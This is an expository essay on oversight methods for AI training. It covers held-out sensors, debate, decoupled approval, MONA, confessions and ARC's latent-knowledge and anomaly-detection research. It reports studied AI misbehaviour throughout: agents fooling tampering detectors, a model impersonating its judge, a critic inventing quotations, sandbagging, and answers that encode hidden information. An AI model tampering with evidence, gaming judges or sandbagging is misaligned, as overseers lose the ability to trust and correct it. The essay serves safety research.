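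This difference affects most uses of the theory in training. An employer has to offer terms that a worker will accept, but a policy can't refuse its rewards, so developers can use ones that no employee would tolerate. A worker can also read the contract and avoid a punishment without suffering it, whereas reinforcement learning teaches a policy to avoid a penalty mainly through attempts that receive it. A penalty therefore does little to prevent a way of faking results that the policy never tried in training. A language model can understand written rules, but the cheating in recent benchmarks often occurred despite them.

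Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a different lesson from the comparison. Human contracts are nearly always incomplete, yet they often work because people interpret them using shared norms, laws and expectations. A contractor knows he shouldn't hide a broken pipe behind a new wall, even if the contract doesn't say so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that could fill the gaps in its instructions in a similar way. In the effort model, such an agent would dislike falsification for its own sake, so its $k$ would be higher however technically easy it is to fake results. But developers would have to train this reluctance too, and an evaluator can mistake apparent reluctance for real reluctance.

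More recent work has mostly extended the theory without removing these difficulties. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, is a problem of hidden information and conflicting aims that mechanism design already describes. The shared vocabulary may help researchers find relevant results, but they would still need to work out how hard it would be for a particular system to fake a particular result.

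That unknown cost is probably the greatest obstacle to using the theory. Consider an evaluator who believes that $a=1$ and $k=4$ and sets the reward at 0.8. She expects a score of 1. The next model comes back with a score of 4. Since the score equals

$$b\left(\frac1a+\frac1k\right),$$

it fits very different models. If $k$ has fallen to 0.25, the agent does 0.8 units of real work, exactly as before, and falsifies 3.2. If honest work has become much easier instead, with $a$ at about 0.21 and $k$ still at 4, the agent does 3.8 units of real work and falsifies 0.2. The surplus is −0.8 in the first case and about 2.2 in the second. She should cut the reward sharply in one case and raise it in the other, but the score is the same.

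Changing the reward and watching how the score responds wouldn't help her, because the score is proportional to $b$ in both cases. She needs evidence whose value depends on $e$ and $m$ separately. In *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025), the principal has to create the evidence that can prove a breach as well as write the contract. Even a few audits that reliably separated real work from falsification would help the evaluator with the score of 4 more than any further adjustment of the reward.

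## Better evidence from outside the system

An evaluator who can't tell from the score whether work is real or falsified can get better evidence without looking inside the model. She can keep a sensor in reserve, use other AI systems to look for faults, approve actions before she sees their results, or reward the agent separately for an honest account of what it did. If these methods work well enough, evaluators may be able to evaluate systems whose work they can't follow in detail.

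### Sensors that training never uses

Suppose the SmartVault's owners install a second camera on a closed circuit. They leave it out of the model that predicts the video and never use its pictures to score a plan, so the search doesn't favor plans that fool this camera. If the search picks a plan that tapes a photograph over the first lens, the second camera will probably show an empty pedestal. The owners will know something has gone wrong, even if they can't work out how.

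Held-out tests serve the same purpose for code. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. The training reward rose, but the programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept out of training.

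A held-out sensor loses some of its value once people act on what it shows, even if they only discard the policies that fail the check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 training runs produce a policy that guards the diamond, 78 produce a fake that the second camera exposes, and 2 produce a fake that fools both cameras. If the owners discard every run that fails and try again, the policy they keep has about a 91% chance (20 in 22) of guarding the diamond. If the task is so hard that only 1 run in 100 produces a policy that guards the diamond, and 2 still produce fakes that fool both cameras, that chance falls to one in three. Adding the second camera to the reward is worse, because training will then reinforce the rare fakes that fool it.

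*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent can learn to evade a tampering detector used in its training. The agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world, where the distance between two blocks stored the reward, so an agent could raise its reward by pushing a block. The researchers trained a neural network to detect tampering, and it caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had never trained against it. They then trained a new agent with the detector, penalizing suspected tampering and ending the episode immediately if the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. The new agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the early end.

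Christiano and colleagues had two worries about relying on more sensors, and both still apply when a sensor is held out of training. A plan that swaps the diamond for a good replica would fool the held-out camera too, even though nothing in training had favoured fooling it. The vault's AI would also still be searching for plans that fool the owners and withholding what it knew. These are good reasons not to treat a held-out sensor as a guarantee, but they count much less against installing one as an alarm.

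### Assistants and opponents

A reviewer with ten minutes can also ask another AI to look for faults in the work. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more adversarial version called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides who wins. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth if an equally capable opponent had a reason to expose them.

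Debate seems to help people somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement, whether true or false, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This comparison makes debate look slightly better than it is, because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

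People also respond to style. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tactics moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). They helped the accuser of an innocent suspect in some debates and the accuser of the culprit in others, so they won votes without making the verdicts more reliable. The researchers kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt would probably have a smaller effect. Training could produce more effective tactics than the researchers devised, but it could also teach both sides the same tactics, which might then partly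 cancel out.

When the judge is an AI, the benefit depends heavily on which models take part. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as without the critic.

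The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than only summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could measure both conditions before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable to the first critique.

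Weak judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. However, a consensus is poor evidence when both models share a blind spot or would gain from agreeing on a false answer.

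None of these experiments trained the debaters, although the objection to Millidge and Leike is about what training selects for. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model at Google DeepMind was rewarded by a weaker, fixed judge for solving mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of cases. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

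In the debate version, the same model played the author of a solution and its critic. If a share $r$ of the judge's votes accepted the solution, the author received a reward of $r$ and the critic received $1-r$. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining, which is probably more useful because people without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

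But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won nearly every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but it also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was criticising. Letting the solution's author reply repaired some of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the players, debate training probably leads them to exploit the judge.

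In this experiment, the judge could read the whole solution, so the critic only had to help the judge understand what was already there. But when a code reviewer reads a log that omits an error message, a critic that reads the same log knows no more about the missing message than she does. The critic can help if it has its own access to the machine and can rerun the command, or if it knows enough about the agent to guess what is missing.

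Even a capable and honest critic can fail when an argument is too long or complicated to check. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two primes. The debater supports this by stating that the number has no factor between 2 and some number $X$, and none between $X$ and the large number's square root. The honest debater can quickly show with a standard test that the number isn't prime, so one of the statements must be false, but may not be able to say which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to find the factor by repeatedly halving the range, and nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers.

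Human debaters have built similar arguments about ordinary physics problems, and neither side could find the faulty step in them. Random checks don't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random will miss it 99% of the time.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a theoretical reply. One debater breaks the claim into parts, and the other gives each part a probability instead of having to name the false one. In the example, the honest debater could give each statement 50%, and the dishonest debater can't profitably dispute those numbers without knowing which statement is false. This works well for two parts, but with 1,000 parts and one of them false, the average probability is 99.9%, and overestimating each by a tenth of a percentage point is enough to make the argument look sound. Christiano and colleagues also argue that in the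 worst case AI assistants would not be enough, however good they were.

### Approval before the result

Evaluators can also protect a judgment by making it before the agent can affect the evidence. If the vault's AI proposes covering the lens and the owner scores the proposal before the AI acts, the covered lens can't influence her score. Asking a person to approve every action in advance is impractical, so Uesato and colleagues devised a substitute called decoupled approval.

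In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the evaluator rates the other. Only the rating changes the policy. Tampering may inflate the rating that arrives at that moment, but that rating is for the separately drawn action, so the tampering gets no special credit.

Suppose that the evaluator rates honest work at 1 and tampering at 0, but that tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. Ordinary training credits work with 1 and tampering with 10. With separate draws, and a policy that picks each action half the time, ratings are 5 too high on average whichever action the evaluator rates. Work now gets 6 and tampering gets 5. The difference between them is 1, exactly as it should be. In general, if $\delta(k)$ is the true approval of the rated action $k$ and $c(a)$ is the distortion caused by the action $a$ that the agent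 carried out, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rating of }k]=\delta(k)+\mathbb{E}[c(a)].$$

The last term is the same for every $k$, so it doesn't change which action training favours.

In the apple-collecting world, a standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true score of 1.0. The better of two agents with decoupled approval tampered in 6% and scored 13.7. That nearly matched an agent whose reward no action could alter, which also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes and scored 14.8. Separating the two actions explains only part of the improvement, because an agent that received approval for each action it took, with no credit for later rewards, tampered in just 18%. The evaluator was also a program that had learned from true rewards which actions were good, and real evaluators would know less.

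The guarantee holds only if tampering distorts every rating equally. If the agent instead persuades the evaluator that tampering is a good idea, only the ratings of tampering go up. In the example, adding 10 to only those ratings would give tampering an average of 5 and work an average of 1, so training would favour tampering again.

MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, applies a similar idea to plans that take many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an early step that disables a sensor can earn credit for everything the agent gets away with later. MONA credits each step only with

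$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r^I+r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the evaluator's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the evaluator in advance. She doesn't have to recognise tampering, as long as she has no reason to approve the steps that lead to it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on sensor tampering in a small grid world. An agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, for a reward of 1 minus 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice, which increases its total reward as long as doing so takes fewer than 100 extra moves. Agents that optimised over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. The MONA agent pushed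 one box into the hole without blocking the camera.

This clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but the researchers computed the approval from the intended behaviour, so the evaluator always had the correct step to judge against. When they added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without any tampering, but developers of a real system would have to find it without knowing whether the agent was tampering.

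The approval must also be independent of results. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on them from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. When an AI rater supplied the approval for the rewriting step, MONA kept nationality out of the decisions. When the approval came from a frozen model's decisions on the rewritten text, the model being trained learned to hint at nationality through the tone of that text.

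That is a reason to be careful with the hindsight feedback that *RLHS* recommends. Farquhar and colleagues accept that showing people the results of advice can reduce flattery, but warn that it also rewards agents for shaping those results. They would collect approval in advance and use other methods against single-step fakes, which MONA does not prevent. Examples of these fakes are hard-coding the expected answers in one edit and giving a persuasive but false argument for a bad action. Smaller steps help only if the evaluator can judge each one.

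MONA's drawback is that it doesn't reward good plans if the evaluator can't foresee that they are good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had great difficulty teaching that move, because nobody would have approved it beforehand. Giving up such moves would have been pointless in Go, where the final score is reliable. But suppose that one strange plan would earn a company 9, that another would appear to earn 10 but actually lose 20, and that the evaluator expects 3 from either. If an ordinary plan is worth 5, approval in advance selects it and earns 4 less than the first strange plan would have, while training on apparent results selects the second and loses 20. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for future systems whose plans people can't follow, and think better monitoring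 is enough for today's.

### A separate reward for an honest account

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith points out that people who evaluate a human colleague's research often have good evidence that the colleague is honestly trying, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. One way to get some is to ask the AI for it and reward truthful answers.

OpenAI researchers proposed a way to do this in 2025, and *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains it further. After a model finishes a task, it is asked for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, says whether its answer achieved each point, and notes any doubts or judgment calls. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The model keeps whatever reward it earned on the task, even if the confession reveals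 that it cheated.

The argument for this is that confessing is easier than lying well. Suppose a model has fooled the tests for a programming problem and has a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a false denial. It can instead show the judge how it fooled the tests. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by confessing.

In one experiment, the same weak judge scored both the model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the true count. As training went on, the answers got worse and the judge got worse at spotting their failures, but the confessions became steadily more accurate, until nearly 100% were right. This is encouraging evidence that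 training against a poor judge can still improve confessions.

The fault in that experiment was easy to check once the model had pointed it out. Judging is harder when a fake is so good that a false claim of success looks just like a true one. If the judge accepts true claims of success 95% of the time, it will accept the false one equally often, so a model does better by confessing only if the judge accepts admissions more than 95% of the time. Developers could train the judge to accept admissions more often, but then models would have an incentive to confess to faults in work that has none.

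Results on new kinds of tasks were mostly good. Training generally made a model that had misbehaved more likely to say so and to count the misbehavior as a failure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, in which models may deliberately give wrong answers because a high score would prevent their release. After training, the model more often admitted its answers were wrong without saying it had wanted to avoid the high score. Confessions are less reliable when the model was confused than when it knowingly cheated. Because they follow a fixed form, they may also leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. On a set of tests from other research, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the model's written reasoning.

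Confessions don't remove the incentive to fake the original task, because the model keeps its reward even after it confesses. This is deliberate, because taking the reward back would discourage the model from confessing. Developers can still use a confession to reject the work or repair the test that the model exploited.

### Evidence that the agent can't reach

All four methods require some part of the evidence to lie beyond the policy's influence. For a held-out sensor, that part is the sensor itself, and for debate, it is the judge's ability to check what the opponent says. Approval in advance requires an evaluator whom the agent hasn't misled about its plans, and a confession requires a judge who won't accept a false denial as readily as an honest admission. Without such evidence, even an ideal learner would fail. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an agent whose feedback always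 changes to the same number, so it learns nothing about the evaluator's real opinion. The audit condition fails for the same reason, because a fake that changes every piece of evidence can't be detected.

Even if existing agents can't change the evidence, an agent trained to change it might. The tampering detector missed nothing when tested on existing agents, but failed once an agent trained against it. A better test would hold the outcome fixed and train an agent to change the reserved evidence. For example, the owners of the vault could leave the pedestal empty and reward an agent for making the held-out camera show a diamond. They could also reward an agent for getting a bad plan approved or a false denial accepted. They would need to check separately that the evidence changes when the outcome does, because a camera stuck on one picture would pass this test but be useless to an evaluator.

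If an agent trained this way fails in all 300 attempts, its success rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. But a rate just under 1% would still be far too high for evidence that guides a training run of a million attempts. Developers would therefore need a much longer test for evidence they train on than for an alarm they seldom consult, and they would have to repeat the test for each more capable model.

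## Asking the system what it knows

Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is meant to find ways to get truthful answers from a model even when no judge could tell a true answer from a false one. Christiano and colleagues want the SmartVault's predictor to report what it must already represent to make its predictions, such as a hacked camera. If the owners could trust its answer to "Is the camera showing what is in the room?", they could reject any plan that got a "no" without understanding how the tampering worked.

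The questions are about plain facts, such as whether a diamond is in a room, not about what the AI intends or whether a plan is good. A solution also has to let the model answer them without needing much more computation to train and run, and without doing its original job much worse.

### Two reporters with the same training record

The predictor works out what a plan will lead to, then produces the video. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. People train the reporter by labelling examples with the answers they believe are right.

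They hope training will produce a direct translator, a reporter that puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The direct translator would find the points where the diamond is and name the place.

Training might instead produce a human simulator, a reporter that uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person would conclude from them. It doesn't use anything else the predictor has inferred, including the hack.

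Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $o$ the actions and video that a person can see, and $q$ a question. If $H(o,q)$ is the answer a person would give, the two reporters are

$$\text{direct translator}=T(z,q),\qquad \text{human simulator}=H(o,q).$$

The training labels are human answers too, so they also equal $H(o,q)$. The simulator therefore fits them perfectly, while the translator fits them only where the person is right. The table shows some answers to "Is the diamond in the room?", assuming the predictor is always right.

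| Situation | Truth | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the thief in full view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No | No |
| The thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | No | No | No | No |
| The thief leaves a replica that fools the labeller | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| After training, a stronger AI hacks the camera undetectably | No | None | No | Yes |

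In the first three situations, the reporters give the same answers, so training can't favour either one. The replica case favours the simulator, because the labeller's mistake means the honest answer is marked wrong. If labellers make 50 such mistakes in 10,000 examples, the translator has 50 answers marked wrong and the simulator has none. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same people would raise the translator's count to about 500. Random slips do less damage because neither reporter can predict them.

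Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels contain no mistakes. Even then, the two reporters score equally in training, and the owners can't tell which one they have until the hack in the last row, when the simulator's answer would mislead them.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues examine possible solutions through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a possible situation where it would produce a bad reporter. The situation counts only if the reporter's answer is plainly false and the model understands the question and has the relevant facts. The test case is usually a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. People in this case also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. Real neural networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues would find it strange if a method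 that worked on them failed in this simple case.

The obvious method is to train the reporter only on questions so easy that people are sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the reporter would then answer harder questions honestly too, since the predictor already has to understand what is happening. But the human simulator also answers the easy questions correctly, and under their rules that is enough to reject the method.

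A person could instead operate the vault herself, try to fool someone who is watching, and label the results from her own knowledge. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9. The observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitated this observer would get the label wrong. Unfortunately, a reporter that imitated an extremely thorough person, who checks for all 100 flaws, would get it right, yet it would still miss an attack based on a transistor effect that no human understands.

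AI assistants might teach people about such effects. Even if the assistants are honest and methods such as debate work as intended, the breaker can object that this teaching may require too much computation. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. People and their assistants learn by forming and testing hypotheses, which may take far more computation. For example, training an AI to predict how proteins fold could well take much less computation than training one that can also explain why. If people don't have enough computation to learn everything the predictor knows, a reporter that imitates the best-informed people will share their gaps in knowledge.

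Imitative generalization tries to avoid that drawback. It searches directly for the change to people's Bayes net that would most improve their predictions, and people then use the improved net to label examples. But the best net for prediction may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. Someone with a perfect model of every atom in the vault could predict each pixel of the video, but would still have to work out which atoms were the diamond.

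Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones ontology identification. They worry less about models that describe the world in terms of atoms than about models that use messy concepts with no short explanation. Some computations in large language models may already resemble such concepts. If a model used them, people would be back at the original problem, with a model that predicts very well and no reliable way to read plain facts from it. They might quickly recognise the right match if they saw it, but nobody has described how they would do so for every possible model.

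### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If labels can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, developers might use differences in how the two work to favour the translator. They could add a penalty to the training objective for some feature that human simulators have and direct translators lack.

A penalty on complexity can favour the translator when the predictor is small and the simulator when it is large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but that dictionary grows with the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model of human reasoning takes 1,000 units to describe and the dictionary takes one unit for every 100 parts of the predictor. For a predictor of 50,000 parts, the dictionary takes 500 units and the penalty favours the translator. If the predictor grows to 500,000 parts,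 the dictionary takes 5,000 units and the penalty favours the simulator.

Penalizing computation time is more promising. The simulator must reason from the video to a human conclusion, whereas the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. That saving might grow as predictors get larger. The method fails if the reasoning in the training examples is fairly easy for a person, because simulating her then takes a fixed amount of computation, while the translator may have to search a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever set of training questions that would give the translator a lasting advantage.

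A related penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor computes the video last, so the penalty falls on reporters that wait for it. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. But suppose a careful robber hacks the camera first and takes the diamond only if he is sure nobody will notice. Once he has hacked the camera, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the predictor hasn't yet computed whether he will take it. The penalty would then favour a reporter that gives a false answer early over an honest one that has to wait.

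Developers could also compare answers across many situations. If two plans are nearly identical but a person can see the tampering in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating a person. Choosing the sets of situations at random would make it hard to prepare consistent false answers. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to give answers that pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. If the checks depend only on human reasoning, passing them might still take less computation than translating a very large predictor. Christiano and colleagues describe this last argument as far from watertight.

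The counterexamples to the penalties mostly rely on combining a predictor so large or strange that translation takes a lot of computation with a human model that takes little to simulate. Each penalty makes that combination harder to arrange. Christiano and colleagues found this progress encouraging, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50% and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

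### The prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if it got past every counterexample ARC had listed by then. ARC then described new counterexamples to the winning ideas.

One honourable mention went to the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. The camera could show the same picture whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, but the direct translator doesn't. Developers could therefore reward a reporter when its answers respond to changes in the predictor's internal state.

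A reporter can earn that reward with random answers. Suppose a person who saw the picture would think the diamond was 90% likely to be safe. The reporter can take some arbitrary digit from the predictor's state and answer "stolen" whenever the digit is 7. Its answers vary with the state, and the person would consider each one possible, but they have nothing to do with the diamond. On the training questions, where people are sure of the answer, the reporter gives the answer they expect.

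A common prize-winning idea was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help little. But a reporter could hide information for the second AI in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Developers could drop irrelevant questions like that one, though they would have more trouble with the question of tampering, because when tampering is plausible but undetectable, either answer fits what people can see.

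Sam Marks won a prize for requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief raises a screen with a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. On the tenth attempt, raising the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts but not on the tenth, although the tenth hardly differs from the ninth. A direct translator would report all ten. The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in something like sentences. Adding the word "not" changes such a description only slightly but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

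Another winning proposal resembles what ARC considers a common hope among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest as it grows. Developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly larger than the last, and adjust the reporter a little each time. Translation might be the easiest method for the first predictor, and small updates might then be easier than switching to simulation. This could fail if a later predictor starts predicting in an entirely new way. Even if it uses the new way only a little at first, an honest reporter would have to learn to translate it from scratch, and adding a human simulator for that part could be easier.

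Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered. This is weak evidence that the list of approaches was fairly complete, though the entrants had all started from the same account of the problem.

### Looking for an unusual mechanism

ARC later turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, an approach that needs no translation into human concepts. On nights when the owners are sure the diamond is safe, the predicted video shows a diamond because there is one in front of the camera. If an algorithm could extract that explanation from the predictor's internal workings, it could check whether the same explanation accounts for the diamond in the predicted video of a new plan. If the plan involved hacking the camera, the picture would have a different cause, and the owners could reject the plan without knowing what that cause was.

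The method only has to detect that something is different, which seems easier than identifying what. But harmless changes can also alter the cause of a picture. If the owners install an infrared lamp, the detector will raise a false alarm unless it can determine that the new pictures still come from a real diamond. The nights they use as a reference must also be free of successful tampering, or a hacked camera could be part of the normal explanation.

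Anomaly detection requires an explanation of the model's normal behaviour, and by 2025 ARC was focusing on how to find one. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes this change of agenda. The visitor thought ELK made sense philosophically but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more concrete goal, which is to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as well as one could by testing it on random inputs. Suppose that a model causes a catastrophe only when three things go wrong together, each with a probability of one in a million. If its structure shows that the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

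$$(10^{-6})^3=10^{-18}.$$

Someone who only tested the model would need about $10^{18}$ trials to see one catastrophe, but about 3 million trials are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities.

ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, concerns an estimator $G$ that receives the network's parameters $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$ of its structure. In a simplified form, it requires

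$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta(x)],$$

where $M_\theta(x)$ is the network's output on a random input $x$. The estimator may take about as long as running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, which is how many random tests would give the same expected squared error. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it has to match 10,000 tests. (The full version asks many related questions about each network, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.)

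The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has not defined this formally, but it roughly means that the estimator never assumes that unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour it has examined. For example, a network might have about a million possible inputs and output 1 on each of the 100 that someone tries. Random testing suggests that the average output is 1. If the explanation gives no reason to expect anything but zero on the other inputs, a mechanistic estimator puts the average at about 0.0001. This caution seems absurd for an ordinary program, but it is reasonable for an AI that may behave well only while someone is watching.

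### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had estimators that matched sampling on some mathematical problems, such as estimating the permanent of a random matrix. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher describes the agenda and counts among its best results an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network, usually more efficiently than sampling. ARC also started a public contest to improve on its algorithms for these networks.

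That result is for networks with random parameters, but the networks that matter for safety have been trained. Training builds structure that the estimator has to learn about from the explanation. The same researcher writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Earlier experiments tried to estimate how likely small language models were to produce very rare outputs. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that used the models' internals beat simple random testing, but the best methods that didn't use them did even better.

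ARC plans to watch a network throughout its training and record new structure as it appears. One reason is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a finished network's parameters were scrambled this way, nobody could understand it by inspecting them, but someone who had watched the network develop might still be able to explain it.

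Anomaly detection itself has made little progress. The researcher thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to hide other aims, and reward hacking. But he can't explain how it would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either. Nobody has stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and he calls it "mostly on the back burner", although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

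Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he bases the plan on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, and he hopes that a similar search could find their explanations.

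He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The plan is a backup in case existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which he thinks is 20% to 30% likely. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that ARC can find the explanations. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that an algorithm with a limited budget has to decide which parts of a network are most worth explaining, which seems extremely hard and which nobody knows how to do. According to a later reply, the plan has become much more concrete since then and no longer seems to need such a step. The successes so far are on much simpler problems than the one he describes, so they don't settle the disagreement.

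### Is the standard too strict?

ARC accepts that its worst-case standard may miss strategies that would work thanks to how real networks are built. Christiano and colleagues defended the standard partly because researchers can test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment takes. They also feared that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another.

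But the counterexamples don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Training on easy questions may usually produce honest answers to hard ones. Experiments can test this, but people can check a reporter only where they have another way to know the truth. The reporter matters most where they have none. Researchers can partly get around this by keeping some facts they know hidden from the people who label the data.

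### What does a network know?

ELK also assumes that a network has knowledge to elicit. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they list signs that together strongly suggest it. For example, some feature of the network's computation should reliably correlate with the fact in question, and the network should make better predictions because of that. They expect to recognise clear cases and to leave borderline ones for later.

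Readers questioned this in the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*. One argued that even "the same diamond" depends on how people carve up the world, so the answer doesn't exist independently for the model to find. Another doubted that a fact could be unambiguous if no observation would settle it. The reply was that one can imagine a simple universe in which the diamond clearly stayed in the room, even though no one there could find out. That seems right for the diamond, but probably less so for most of what evaluators want to know, such as whether a program does what its users wanted.

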